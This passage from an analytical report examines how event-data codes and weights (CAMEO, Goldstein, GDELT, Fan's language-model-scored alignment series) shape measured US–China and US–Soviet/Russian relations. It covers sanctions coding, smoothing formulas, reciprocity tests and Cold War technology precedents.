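Current users of CAMEO disagree about when to use code 163 and when to use 172. GDELT Cloud, an event-data service that writes its own definitions for CAMEO's codes, codes export bans and sanctions designations of firms as 163 and expressly excludes both from 172. Fan told his language model to use 163 for broad economic sanctions and 172 for targeted ones. Fan and colleagues gave their model a similar instruction, and it coded the 42 Entity List additions of 2024 as 172. With table weights, the same act would score −8.0 in GDELT Cloud's dataset and −5.0 in Fan and colleagues'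 dataset.

GDELT Cloud is not entirely consistent either. Its general guide places sanctions in force under the wider heading of coercion, which includes code 172 but not 163. GDELT Cloud also has separate domains for technology and corporate news, and it gives no conflict–cooperation score to anything in them. If software files a chip restriction as technology news, the act disappears from the series. An analyst who reads the missing value as zero would be treating the restriction as neutral.

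The choice of category matters much more than the small changes that Schrodt had in mind. The seven US–China events that Fan and colleagues record for 2024 can serve as a test. With their codes and Schrodt's weights, the three meetings score +2.5, +1.0 and +1.9. The tariffs, which they coded as sanctions, score −8.0, and the exercises around Taiwan score −7.2. The sanctions on suppliers to Russia's arms industry and the Entity List additions score −5.0 each. The average of the seven is −2.8.

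If the coder instead treats the last two acts as embargoes, the average falls to −3.7, and if the coder treats them as reductions in relations, it rises to −2.5. Changing both weights by half a point, which is closer to what Schrodt meant by a small variation, would move the average by only 0.14. His reply therefore holds for small changes to the weights but does not cover a dispute over the category. The choice of category should leave the timing of ups and downs mostly unchanged if the coder treats all chip rules alike, but it may change how a year of export controls compares with a year of military incidents.

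The embargo reading is the best of the three. It depends on what the act restricts, which is trade, and a coder can usually see that in the text of the rule. Under either of the other readings, a chip rule would score as less hostile than a threat to impose sanctions (−5.8), so a government that threatened a rule and then issued it would appear to have softened.

The drawback is that −8.0 is severe for a narrow rule, and the weight does not depend on the size of the act. The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, notes that a protest by 10 people gets the same score in GDELT as one by 10,000. Likewise, a licence requirement for one Chinese firm would score the same as a ban on selling advanced chips to the whole country.

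It is sensible to calculate the series with the embargo weight and then repeat it with −5.0 and −4.0, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the weight. When a government relaxes a chip rule, the coder should use the easing category that matches how the restriction was coded. Easing economic sanctions has a weight of +7.0 and easing administrative sanctions +5.0, so mixing the two categories would create a gain or loss unrelated to policy.

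### Old weights on new codes

The renumbering in the table above is easy to miss. In the older web codebook, which Parus Analytics' *CAMEO* (2003) dates to December 2003, code 163 means halting negotiations and 166 means an embargo. Schrodt's weights of March 2007 use the same numbers for these acts. Six months later, *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) moved embargoes to 163 and halted negotiations to 164, and gave 166 to the expulsion or withdrawal of peacekeepers, inspectors and aid agencies. Its note on diplomatic relations still mistakenly directs coders to the old code, 163, for negotiations.

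An analyst who applies the March weights to events coded under the September codebook would score every embargo as a halted negotiation, at −6.5 instead of −8.0. Other mismatches cause larger errors. Code 016 is an expression of sympathy in the March file, weighted +3.4, but a denial of responsibility in the September codebook. If Beijing denied that Chinese firms had copied American AI models, the analyst would score the denial as an expression of sympathy. The March file codes such a denial as 127 and weights it −5.0, so the score would be 8.4 points too high.

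Promises of talks can be misscored in the same way. In Parus Analytics' *Agree*, part of the older codebook, code 038 means agreeing to meet or negotiate. By March 2007, 038 meant a willingness to accept mediation, scored at +7.0, and a willingness to meet had moved to 036, scored at +4.0. If a government's agreement to an AI dialogue were coded 038 under the older codebook and scored with the 2007 table, its score would be three points too high.

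Later tables solve most of this. KEDS Project's *cameo.scale* (2019), a file for the statistics program R, has weights matched to the September 2007 version. Parus Analytics' *CAMEO Event Data Codebook* lists two more versions, one from 2009 that ICEWS research used and one from 2012. Even when the code numbers match, the weights can differ slightly. For example, GDELT Cloud gives halted negotiations −7.0, half a point below Schrodt's figure. The simplest way to check which numbering a dataset uses is to read about ten of its events with code 163. If they describe walkouts from talks and not sanctions, the data follow the old numbering.

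### Adjusting scores for context

A fixed weight for each type of event ignores the circumstances. The first meeting after a long freeze gets the same score as a routine annual one, although governments and reporters would treat them very differently. A language model that reads a description of the event can take those circumstances into account.

Fan and colleagues instruct their model to choose the CAMEO code first and base the score mainly on that code's usual weight. The model may then adjust the score for the particular case, within limits. Diplomatic protests and minor sanctions should score between −2 and −5, severe sanctions, threats and mobilisations between −5 and −8, and military attacks below −8. A first meeting after years of hostility may score higher than a routine one, but no routine meeting should score as high as a major peace treaty. The model has to justify each score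 in writing. They also give the model a set of example cases with fixed scores, which are the same for every pair of countries.

When an act involves a third country, the model scores it by what it means for the two countries being measured. In the US–Russia record, American military aid to Ukraine in 2022 counts as a hostile act, at −8.0. A coder using a fixed table and looking only at the type of act would have scored it as one of the friendliest. This matters for chip controls too, because Washington also presses allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales to China.

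The model's adjustments are larger than "limited" suggests. Its scores for the seven US–China events of 2024 differ from Schrodt's weights for the same codes by an average of 1.8 points. Some of the changes are sensible. For example, the model gave +4.0 when the two militaries resumed their talks on incidents at sea after a two-year suspension, while an unspecified consultation gets +1.0. Others are harder to defend. The model scored the Entity List additions (−7.0) as more hostile than the tariff increases (−6.5), although the table weights for the codes it chose are −5.0 and −8.0 respectively. Because some adjustments went up and others down, the average for the year moved only from −2.8 to −2.4.

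The model's scores also seem to depend too little on the size of an act. In Fan's database, the sweeping sanctions that the United States and its allies imposed on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine score −7.5, only half a point lower than adding 42 Chinese companies to a licensing list. The two scores come from related databases with slightly different instructions, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is still far too small for measures of such different scope. Part of the reason is that the scoring scale has only a few points between a serious sanction and an armed attack.

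Fan's human audit doesn't show whether these scores are right, because a codebook rule that scores export controls as too hostile would affect the coders and the model equally.

For acts about AI, it helps to record both the table weight and the model's adjusted score, along with the event code and the codebook version. The analyst should also record how much each act covers, such as the number of firms affected or the value of the trade, because neither method measures this well.

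## Building the US–China baseline

After scoring each act, an analyst has to combine the scores into a series, and how they do this can matter more than the weights. The model's scores for the seven US–China acts that Fan and colleagues list for 2024 add up to −17 and average −2.4. The four material acts average −7.1, and the three meetings average +3.8. All of these figures are correct, so to say that relations were bad in 2024, an analyst has to pick one rule and apply it to the other years too.

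### Sums, means and conflict shares

The table below shows four invented months. Every meeting scores +1.0 and every embargo −8.0, as in Schrodt's weights. The last column uses the Peking University conflict index from *Risk Analysis*, which adds the number of material conflict events to half the number of verbal conflict events, divides by the total number of events and multiplies by 100.

| Month | Records | Sum | Mean | Sum of hostile scores | Conflict index |
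|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 60 meetings | +60 | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Crisis | 60 meetings, 4 embargoes | +28 | +0.44 | −32 | 6.3 |
| Same crisis, triple the news coverage | 180 meetings, 12 embargoes | +84 | +0.44 | −96 | 6.3 |
| Same crisis, more talks | 100 meetings, 4 embargoes | +68 | +0.65 | −32 | 3.8 |

Four embargoes in a month would be a severe crisis, but the mean stays positive because 60 meetings outweigh them. The sum falls by more than half, but it also depends on how much the press reports. With triple the coverage, the same crisis has a higher sum than the quiet month. In the last row, officials respond to the crisis by meeting more often, and both the sum and the mean rise although neither government has lifted an embargo.

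GDELT's US–China records have the same problem. According to *Event Types*, another page of the Peking University site, the most frequent acts are consultations, public statements and expressions of intent to cooperate, all neutral or mildly friendly.

The simplest remedy is to keep hostile and friendly scores separate. Shen, Yuan and colleagues did this with GDELT data for 1979–2016 in *近40年中美地缘政治关系波动及背景解析* (2019). They conclude that serious American hostility toward China was already growing late in Obama's presidency, but that continuing cooperation masked it. Their index is a monthly sum, so differences in news coverage make the 1980s hard to compare with the 2010s. Their main comparisons are more reliable because they compare American and Chinese acts within the same presidency, when both received roughly the same coverage.

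Extra coverage has little effect on the conflict index, but the index doesn't account for severity. A tariff counts as much as an armed attack, and two denunciations count as much as either. The index also depends on how many meetings take place, so it could have risen in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most official travel, without any increase in hostile acts. The index for the seven acts of 2024 is 57, or 50 if the analyst classifies the tariffs as verbal conflict.

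### Correcting for news coverage

Dividing by the number of events corrects for the volume of news but not for changes in its content. If a dataset adds sources that mostly report routine diplomacy, the mean rises. Even the model-compiled data may have drifted this way. Across all pairs of countries, Fan and colleagues report a mean event score of 2.33 for 1950–1990, 3.92 for 1991–2009 and 3.70 for 2010–2024. Some of the increase must be real, since the Cold War ended, but a fuller record of everyday cooperation could explain part of it.

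The Political Relations Index, another measure based on GDELT, adjusts for the growth of news coverage over time and for differences in coverage between pairs of countries. Without the second adjustment, US–China relations, which the world's press follows closely, would be hard to compare with Australia–China relations. *China and the Quad countries*, an article on the Australian website The China Story, uses the index to compare China's relations with Australia, India, Japan and the United States.

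An analyst can also measure how far the US–China score lies from the average for other country pairs in the same period. If better digital archives add friendly events to every pair's record, this comparison removes much of the effect. It works less well if archives have improved more for some countries than for others.

### Months, directions and types of act

Shen and colleagues use monthly data because daily and weekly records have gaps and annual figures are too coarse. Months suit GDELT, which has thousands of records a month, but a dataset with seven acts a year has to be annual because most months would be empty. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying the Experts*, describe repeated spikes in tension over trade and Taiwan in 2025, then a partial recovery after trade agreements near the end of the year. An annual mean would hide these changes by combining them into one figure.

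Where the data record which country acted toward the other, it is worth keeping the two directions separate, because a combined series would hide differences between them. Shen and colleagues find that Chinese hostility toward the United States mostly took the form of many small acts, while American hostility mostly took the form of fewer but larger ones. According to The China Story, China's index toward the United States also fell further than the American index toward China in the second half of the 2010s.

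Restricting the series to material acts would remove empty promises and angry statements, but also most of the cooperation between these two countries. All three friendly acts in the 2024 list are verbal, so a material series for that year would contain only hostile acts. An agreement on AI would appear only if it led to something concrete, such as shared testing. Plotting verbal and material acts as separate lines on one chart works better than plotting either alone.

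### The alignment score

Fan combines the annual figures into a running score that reflects the recent past, and Fan and colleagues apply the same formula to every pair of countries. The annual event score, A, is the mean Goldstein score of the year's acts divided by 10, which puts it between −1 and +1. For 2024 it is −0.24. The alignment score, S, is a weighted average of this figure and the previous year's alignment score:

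S(this year) = (1 − w) × S(last year) + w × A(this year)

The weight w depends on the number of acts this year, n, and on an effective count, N, in which past acts lose 30 percent of their weight each year:

N(this year) = 0.7 × N(last year) + n

w = n ÷ N(this year)

Suppose the record has seven acts every year. The effective count starts at 7, then rises to 11.9, 15.3 and 17.7 over the next three years. It eventually settles at 23.3, where the 30 percent removed by depreciation each year equals the seven new acts. From then on, the newest year has 30 percent of the weight (7 ÷ 23.3), the previous year has 21 percent and the year before that has 14.7 percent, so an act loses about half its influence in two years.

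A year's weight depends on its number of acts. If the effective count starts out the same, a year with 14 acts would have 46 percent of the weight and a year with three acts 16 percent. The score therefore reacts faster in an eventful year, but it also reacts faster when the record becomes denser without more happening.

A year with no recorded acts moves the score 30 percent closer to zero. This makes sense for distant countries that rarely deal with each other, but less sense for enemies who refuse to talk. If Washington and Beijing had a score of −0.4 and then no recorded acts for a year, the score would improve to −0.28.

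The formula also makes the effect of a single act hard to see. Suppose the score stood at −0.4 before 2024, with an effective count of 23.3. The seven acts of 2024 would raise it to about −0.35, since their average of −0.24 is less hostile than the existing level. An eighth act, another sanction scored −7.0, would lower the annual event score from −0.24 to −0.30 but the alignment score by only 0.014. Fan and colleagues treat a change in the alignment score as a sign of improving or deteriorating relations only if it exceeds 0.05 in a year. The alignment score is useful for describing the general state of relations when an AI-specific act took place, but an analyst looking for the effect of that act needs the annual event score or, better, monthly data.

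### Relations from 1950 to 2026

In Fan's data, the US–China alignment score is near −0.4 in the 1960s. It rises to about +0.4 after President Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and drops around 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Relations are more cooperative again as trade grows in the 1990s and China joins the World Trade Organization in 2001. After 2018 the score falls sharply to levels comparable to those of the 1960s.

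Fan and colleagues estimate that the fall around the 2018 trade war was about 0.26, which is one standard deviation of the scores for pairs among 32 major economies. The rise after the 1972 opening was about 0.8, three times as large. The fall around 2018 therefore cannot explain the whole decline from the good years to the recent low. Relations must also have worsened before the trade war, after it, or both.

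Because the curve is smoothed, the acts deteriorated more than it suggests. If the number of acts stays steady, the alignment score reflects 30 percent of a lasting change in the annual event score in the first year, 51 percent by the second and 66 percent by the third. If the alignment score's fall of 0.26 took three years, the annual event score must have dropped by about 0.4, or four points on the Goldstein scale.

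Recent US–China relations look worse when compared with those of other pairs, because the same degree of hostility is more unusual now than it was during the Cold War. Among major economies, the alignment score averaged 0.23 in 1950–1990 (standard deviation 0.29) and 0.32 in 2010–2024 (standard deviation 0.26). A score of −0.4 is therefore about 2.2 standard deviations below the earlier average and 2.8 below the recent one.

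The Political Relations Index, which shows the 2010s in more detail, rose from 1.3 in 2010 to 2.5 in 2012, then more than halved during Obama's second term. China's index toward the United States and the American index toward China both fell in 2017 and 2018, China's further, before recovering in 2019 as the two governments worked out a trade deal. In 2020 China's index dropped below zero for the first time in the decade, and the American index reached its lowest point.

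The timing of turns in the curve is more reliable than the explanations given for them. The China Story attributes the decline in Obama's second term partly to China's removal of presidential term limits, but that happened in March 2018, more than a year after Obama left office. With so many events to choose from, it is easy to find a plausible cause for any turn.

The most recent alignment score is for 2024, so it predates the trade war of 2025 and the improvement that followed. ShanghaiTech University's *中美元首会晤后大国博弈进入“建设性战略稳定”新阶段* (2026) describes President Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, the first by an American president since 2017. By then the two governments had agreed to a tariff truce until November 2026, and China had suspended export controls on critical minerals and rare earths. The university's analysts consider the easing fragile and tactical, with the underlying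 disputes unresolved. Pang's GDELT extract ends in April 2026, a month before the visit.

By November, Da Wei of Tsinghua University was more optimistic. He said in Yicai Global's *China-US Ties Prove More Resilient Than Expected, Tsinghua Scholar Says* (2026) that the relationship was holding up better than many people had expected. The outlet adds that the Democrats' midterm victory had made future American policy toward China less certain.

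The alignment score would take years to reflect an improvement in relations. If it started at −0.4 and every following year had seven acts with an average score of +1.0, it would reach about −0.15 after two years and would not turn positive until the fifth. An analyst who updates the series to 2026 should therefore expect a negative score even if the two governments have recently been fairly friendly.

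### Why the series disagree

GDELT and the model-compiled data both show relations worsening in the late 2010s, but they differ on how much. On the Political Relations Index, only the Chinese direction fell below zero, and only in 2020. On the alignment score, relations returned to the hostility of the 1960s. Much of the difference probably comes from routine contacts, which GDELT records in large numbers and the language model mostly omits.

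The baseline also depends on when the dataset starts. GDELT begins in 1979, the year Washington and Beijing established diplomatic relations. Shen and colleagues describe joint opposition to the Soviet Union as the strategic basis of the relationship at that time. A GDELT series therefore leaves out more hostile years such as those of the 1960s, and a record low in it is a low only relative to a friendlier period.

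Tsinghua's scores, which run to 2025, differ from a mean because each act adds to or subtracts from the existing level. Ten ordinary meetings can raise the Tsinghua score, but they raise a mean only if they are friendlier than the average act. The Tsinghua scale is also less sensitive near its ends. If the effect of a hostile act shrinks in proportion to the distance left to −9, an act that lowers the score by one point when relations are neutral lowers it by only about 0.2 points at −7. After several bad years, the Tsinghua curve could look stable while the annual event score continued to swing.

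*Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* (2026) uses the Tsinghua scores to measure American attitudes toward China. This is questionable because the scores describe the relationship as a whole. A hostile act by Beijing would lower them even if American opinion stayed the same.

Votes in the UN General Assembly give yet another picture. The usual measure, ideal-point distance, estimates each country's position on a line from its voting record and measures the distance between two countries' positions. Fan and colleagues find that it correlates with their US–China alignment score but differs greatly in two periods. The voting measure shows the countries moving sharply apart in the mid-1990s, when the event data show commercial cooperation, and it barely changes as relations deteriorate after 2018. It also can't measure Beijing's position before October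 1971, when the People's Republic took over China's seat.

Voting distance mostly reflects positions on international questions, and those positions can stay the same while two governments quarrel. India and Pakistan vote alike on postcolonial issues despite their wars. Across all pairs of countries, voting distance and the event-based measure have an average rank correlation of only 0.06 after the 1960s. The correlation rises to 0.38 when Fan and colleagues reduce the alignment scores to three broad dimensions. This suggests that votes reflect a country's bloc better than its treatment of a particular partner, which is what matters in a dispute about chips.

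Rogers, Sun and Sun (2024) report in *U.S.-China Tension* that their monthly tension index, built from newspaper articles, moves together with US–China disagreement at the UN. Fan and colleagues also find a correlation for this pair, so the two papers seem to disagree mainly about how well UN votes capture the recent decline. The index also follows the share of bills in Congress that Rogers and colleagues classify as anti-China, so it may partly measure the political mood in Washington, which can change without any new act toward Beijing.

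### How long hostility lasts

The alignment score's formula would smooth even a random series, so the smooth curve alone doesn't show that hostility persists. Fan tested persistence on all country pairs that include a major nation. Changes in the annual event score have a half-life of less than a year, while changes in the alignment score remain detectable for about ten years. Fan attributes this longer persistence to the 30 percent depreciation rate.

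The short half-life applies to departures from a pair's usual level, after removing effects common to all pairs in a given year. It suggests that one bad year between two countries is usually followed by a more normal one. We can't infer from it whether the usual level has shifted, as it may have for the United States and China since 2018.

Shen and colleagues find that past hostility predicts later hostility over longer periods in GDELT's US–China data. They estimate a Hurst exponent, which is above 0.5 when high values tend to follow high values, below 0.5 when a series tends to reverse, and 0.5 when past values don't help predict later ones. For American hostility toward China, the exponent is 0.76 over periods of up to about four years. For Chinese hostility toward the United States, it is 0.69 over periods of up to 16 months and 0.37 over longer ones. American hostility therefore tended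 to last for about a presidential term, while Chinese hostility tended to subside sooner.

Shen and colleagues link the American pattern to the electoral cycle. This is plausible, but 38 years of data contain fewer than ten presidential terms, and GDELT's coverage was uneven for most of them. It is also unclear which series they tested, because they define their index as a monthly sum but describe the persistence test as using monthly averages. If they used sums, slow growth in news coverage could itself look like persistence.

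If the difference between the two countries is real, using a single depreciation rate for both is a simplification. Fan chose 30 percent partly because it fits a four-year electoral cycle, a reason that applies better to the United States than to China.

### Whether each side answers the other

Shen and colleagues describe the two countries' conflict as tit for tat because the distributions of their hostile scores look similar. This is limited evidence, since a distribution ignores the order of events. Two governments could have equal numbers of mild and severe months without ever responding to each other.

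A proper test of reciprocity uses the order of events. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (Minhas, Hoff and Ward, 2015) models ICEWS data on the 50 largest economies from 2001 to 2014, predicting each country's acts toward another from what both did to each other in the previous period. If China's hostility in one period goes with more American hostility in the next, after accounting for America's own earlier acts, that counts as reciprocity. The model also includes the two countries' shared relations with others, because otherwise a quarrel that both have with a third country could look like a response to each other.

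This design is better suited to showing how states behave in general than how the US and China behave. The model has separate terms for each country's influence on others, but its reciprocity terms are the same for all pairs. To learn whether China responds to American chip controls, an analyst would have to fit a model to US–China data alone.

Machine-coded data can also show reciprocity where there is none, because one meeting often produces two records. Of the 20 most-mentioned US–China records on the Peking University site, ten are consultations that form five such pairs, each with the same date and the same actors in reverse order. A test of cooperation within the same month would find near-perfect reciprocity in such records. Hostile acts are less prone to this problem, so a test should start with them.

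Monthly data can also miss real reciprocity. On 6 July 2018, the United States imposed tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and China retaliated the same day. A model that tests only for a response in the following month would miss the retaliation. Even with daily data, the two acts would share a date, so the analyst would have to read the reports to establish which came first.

The available data may end too early to show China's response to American chip controls. ICEWS ends five months after the October 2022 controls and four months before China announced export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips.

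## Using the Cold War as a yardstick

US–Soviet relations went through a full cycle of crisis, détente and renewed hostility, so their record is a natural standard for judging recent scores. Researchers have also used it to test whether great powers respond to each other's actions. But a single curve from 1960 to 2024 makes the comparison with the present look more direct than it is.

### Measures of US–Soviet hostility

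COPDAB's scores for American acts toward Moscow start in 1948, but the original collection ends in 1978, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff extended the US–Soviet data to December 1989 and used the longer series to test three explanations for the end of the Cold War: Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985, the Soviet arms-control initiatives that followed, and American pressure under Reagan. They attribute the improvement in relations largely to Gorbachev's rise to power and give American pressure a smaller role. One drawback of the extension is that the people who coded the late 1980s probably knew how the Cold War had ended.

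WEIS starts too late to cover the Cuban missile crisis. McClelland's (1984) *World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) Project, 1966-1978* describes the archived version, which has 98,043 events from January 1966 to December 1978. Most events come with a short description, but descriptions are missing for September to December 1969, so an analyst cannot check how the coders treated the opening of the strategic arms talks in Helsinki that November.

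The Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on conflicts since 1816, records militarized disputes, each a series of incidents in which states threaten, display or use force. It rates each dispute on five levels of hostility: no militarized action, threat, display of force, use of force, and war. The order is easier to interpret than a Goldstein score, but the levels are coarse. A nuclear alert, such as the American one of October 1973, counts as a display of force, while the seizure of a fishing boat counts as a use of force and ranks higher.

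Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, add that each dispute combines acts of very different severity, so it is hard to tell which acts each side was responding to. The data also contain errors. Douglas Gibler, Steven Miller and Erin Little rechecked the disputes up to 2001 and recommended dropping 251 of them, more than a tenth of the dataset. For AI, the main limitation is that an export ban is not a military act, so the dataset could miss the whole conflict over chips.

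Fan's alignment score for Washington and Moscow is the only one of these measures that covers both the Cuban missile crisis and the invasion of Ukraine. It rises during détente, falls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, recovers under Gorbachev and peaks in 1993 before a long decline.

| Measure | Years | What it rates | Includes 1962 | Includes 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPDAB | 1948–1978, extended to 1989 for this pair | Single acts | Yes | No |
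| WEIS | 1966–1978 | Single acts, once an analyst adds weights | No | No |
| Militarized disputes | 1816–2014 | Whole disputes, on five levels | Yes | No |
| Fan's alignment score | 1960–2024 | Running average of yearly scores | Yes | Yes |

### Whether the great powers answered each other

The best-known test of reciprocity among the United States, the Soviet Union and China is by Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*. They used three event datasets to cover 1948–1989. With three governments, there are six series, one for each government's acts toward each of the other two. They analyzed these with vector autoregression, which predicts each series from earlier values of itself and of the others. This let them test for reciprocity within each pair and for triangular responses, in which one government reacts to how the other two treat each other.

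Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, describe the behaviour of all three governments as a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. Each mostly continued its past behaviour and partly responded to the others. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, none of the three tended to become more cooperative after being treated with hostility. This finding gives little support to the hope that pressure, including chip controls, soon brings a friendlier response.

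The triangular result is harder to apply to the present. Goldstein and Freeman found triangular responses only between Moscow and Beijing, which punished each other for cooperating with Washington. In Fan's data, the China–Russia score was near −0.5 around the border clashes of 1969 and is now near +0.7, so the old pattern may no longer hold.

In a separate 1991 study of the superpowers, Goldstein found that the United States reciprocated more strongly than the Soviet Union over about 40 years. According to Crescenzi and colleagues' summary, American responses were consistent at first but became less so, while Soviet responses became more consistent. A single figure for reciprocity over the whole Cold War would therefore hide two opposite trends, and an estimate from a few years of US–China data could easily apply only to those years.

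By contrast, a 1990 study by Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward, described in the same review, found no short-term reciprocity among the three powers. In their results, each government mainly followed its own past behaviour, and relations returned to a long-run level after a crisis. Both accounts give inertia a large role, but they differ over whether governments respond to each other within weeks or months, or whether reciprocity works as a slow-moving norm.

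Part of the disagreement may come from small provocations that nobody answers. In *The Limits of Reciprocity*, Lebovic (2003) used COPDAB and WEIS to estimate how much conflict each superpower would accept before it retaliated. The United States accepted more than the Soviet Union, and both accepted more after cooperation. An analyst whose model assumes a proportionate response to every hostile act would find only weak reciprocity in such a record. States can also respond in a different field. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, William Dixon's work on COPDAB found that both superpowers tended to answer political acts with political ones, but that American behaviour on military and cultural matters often responded to acts of a different kind. An analyst who looks for China's response to chip controls only among acts about chips could therefore miss it.

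Countries may still cooperate when reciprocity is weak. In *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, Goldstein (1995) used the findings of *Three-Way Street* to build a formal model of US–China relations. In that model, a partial response is nearly as effective as a full one if both governments care enough about the future. The model does not cover AI, where a government might expect an early lead to be decisive and so care less about the future.

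Goldstein and Freeman expected that the great powers would not return to major hostility, based on the pattern they called "two steps forward, one step back". They were wrong about Washington and Moscow if Fan's series is even roughly right.

Reciprocity tests also need many events. The methodologist Gary King objected that events are discrete, while the usual statistical methods assume continuous series. Schneider and colleagues consider this objection serious mainly when each period has few events. Fan's data are too sparse for a reciprocity test, with nine acts for this pair in 1972 and six in 2022.

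### 1972 and 2022 in one dataset

Fan publishes complete records of US–Soviet events in 1972 and US–Russian events in 2022. The same model compiled both records under the same instructions, which avoids the problem of joining datasets.

| US–Soviet acts, 1972 | Score | US–Russian acts, 2022 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I arms-control accords | +9.0 | Exchange of Brittney Griner for Viktor Bout | +7.0 |
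| Agreement on incidents at sea | +8.0 | US-led UN resolution against the invasion | −4.5 |
| Apollo–Soyuz space agreement | +7.5 | Biden calls Putin a war criminal | −5.5 |
| Trade agreement | +7.0 | Russia's suspension from the UN Human Rights Council | −6.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | +7.0 | Sanctions after the invasion | −7.5 |
| Environmental agreement | +6.5 | American military aid to Ukraine | −8.0 |
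| Moscow summit | +6.0 | | |
| Grain deal | +6.0 | | |
| Declaration of Basic Principles | +5.0 | | |
| Mean | +6.9 | Mean | −4.2 |

The 11-point gap is more than half the length of the scale, but it is between 1972, the high point of détente, and 2022, the year of a full-scale invasion. It shows that the scores separate a good year from a terrible one. To learn whether relations are worse now than in the Cold War, an analyst would have to compare 2022 with a bad Cold War year, such as 1962 or 1980.

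The two lists also differ in how they treat third countries. American arms for Ukraine count as a hostile act toward Russia, but the 1972 list omits Soviet arms for North Vietnam, even though Hanoi used Soviet tanks in its spring offensive that year against the American-backed South. It also omits the American mining of Haiphong harbour, the main port for Soviet supplies, two weeks before the Moscow summit. If the analyst added both acts at −8.0, the average for 1972 would fall from +6.9 to +4.2, so the year would still look friendly but no longer free of conflict. The model may have left these acts out because histories of 1972 cover détente and Vietnam separately.

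Six of the nine acts of 1972 come from one trip, Nixon's visit to Moscow in late May. Counting them as a single act at +9.0 would leave four acts with an average of +7.3, so the yearly score would hardly change. But the year would influence the alignment score much less, because its weight depends on the number of acts. With an effective count of 20 the year before, the weight of 1972 would fall from 39 percent to 22 percent. A summit that produces many separate documents therefore moves the curve more than one that puts the same promises into a single treaty.

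Some individual scores are also hard to compare. The 2022 prisoner exchange scores +7.0, the same as the Biological Weapons Convention. Releasing or returning people scores only +1.9 in the WEIS weights that Parus Analytics lists. Using that weight would lower the 2022 average to −5.0. But a fixed table gives every substantive agreement +6.5, so the SALT accords and the environmental agreement get the same score. The model's range of +6.5 to +9.0 for these agreements is more sensible.

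### Why 2014–2024 scores below the Cuban missile crisis

Fan identifies the Cuban missile crisis as the peak of Cold War tension, but the lowest US–Russian values in the series come from 2014–2024. The series begins in 1960, so we can't conclude that relations are worse than during the Berlin blockade or the Korean War. The result is still surprising, because the two governments came close to nuclear war in October 1962.

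The score averages what governments did, while danger depends on what might have followed, so the ranking will seem absurd to a reader who takes the score as a measure of danger. By later accounts, the officers of a Soviet submarine near Cuba considered firing a nuclear torpedo on 27 October 1962. They did not, and the public learned of the episode only decades later. The end of the crisis even improves the year's score, because the agreement to withdraw the missiles is a cooperative act.

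Smoothing also gives more weight to long quarrels than to short crises. If the alignment score is −0.20 and acts in the next year, a crisis year, average −7.0, the score falls to −0.35 when that year has the usual weight of 30 percent. A neutral year afterwards brings it back to about −0.25. If a score instead starts at +0.10 and acts average −4.5 for ten years, it ends at −0.43. This is lower than in the crisis, although no single year was as bad.

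The low score may reflect the loss of agreements as much as a rise in hostility, because it is built from averages. The five hostile acts of 2022 average −6.4. Five friendly acts at +7.0 in the same year would have raised the mean to +0.3, even if the hostile acts were just as severe. During the Cold War, the superpowers often negotiated while they quarreled, and they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than a year after the missile crisis. By 2022, little of that cooperation was left.

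Gaps in the older record should make recent conflict look milder by comparison, so they would not explain the recent low. For pairs that include a major nation, Fan's database has an entry in only 32 percent of years in the 1950s, against 80 percent in the 2020s. In a fuller record, each hostile act has less effect on a pair's annual score. The outbreak of a war goes with a fall of 5.75 points before 1990 and only 1.77 points afterwards. For lesser uses of force, the falls are 2.21 and 0.85 points. If the US–Russian record was diluted in the same way, the true low of recent years would be even lower than the recorded one.

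The dilution may not apply here, though, because the superpowers were always well documented and the model recorded more acts for 1972 than for 2022. I am more worried that the model may select different kinds of acts for different periods. The 2022 list includes an insult and a UN vote, and there were plenty of both in the early 1960s. If the model found only the famous episodes of 1962 but everyday condemnations in 2022, the two averages would describe different things. Leaving out the two verbal acts of 2022 raises that year's mean only from −4.2 to −3.8, so the effect on that year is small. Measuring the effect on 1962 would require going through that year's list in the same way.

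The most reasonable reading is that political relations in 2014–2024 were persistently worse than in most of the Cold War after 1960, with fewer agreements to offset the hostility. The risk of nuclear war could still have been much higher in 1962. Similarly, the US–China score's return to its 1960s level describes the state of relations, not the chance of war.

### Cold War technology acts as precedents

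The United States and the Soviet Union both cooperated and clashed over technology. Four acts, or sets of acts, are useful precedents for AI, although event data cover some better than others. They would score roughly as follows on Goldstein's original scale, with each compared to the closest act that has a score in Fan's data.

| Act | Type of act | Goldstein's weight | Closest act in Fan's data |
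|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline agreement, 1963 | Substantive agreement | +6.5 | Incidents at sea, 1972 (+8.0) |
| Science and technology agreement, 1972 | Substantive agreement | +6.5 | Environmental agreement, 1972 (+6.5) |
| Start of CoCom's export controls, 1950 | Punish or deprive | −5.6 | Sanctions on Russia, 2022 (−7.5) |
| Technology sanctions, 1980 | Punish or deprive | −5.6 | Sanctions on Russia, 2022 (−7.5) |

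Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement in Geneva in June 1963, eight months after the missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The agreement created a direct teletype link between the two capitals and is the obvious precedent for the AI incident channel of 2026. Signing the agreement raises the event score, but the link's value lay in its later use. The two governments exchanged messages over it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, for example. Such messages are private at the time, so a dataset built from news reports would contain few of them, and any it did contain would probably be coded as routine consultations at +1.0.

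The science and technology agreement of May 1972 is closer to AI, because the joint work under it included the use of computers in management. Fan's list for that year omits it but includes the space agreement signed on the same day. Adding it at +6.5 would barely change the yearly average, so the omission matters only to someone studying technology. The Geneva AI talks are similarly missing from the 2024 list, and in both cases the model may have listed the more famous event instead.

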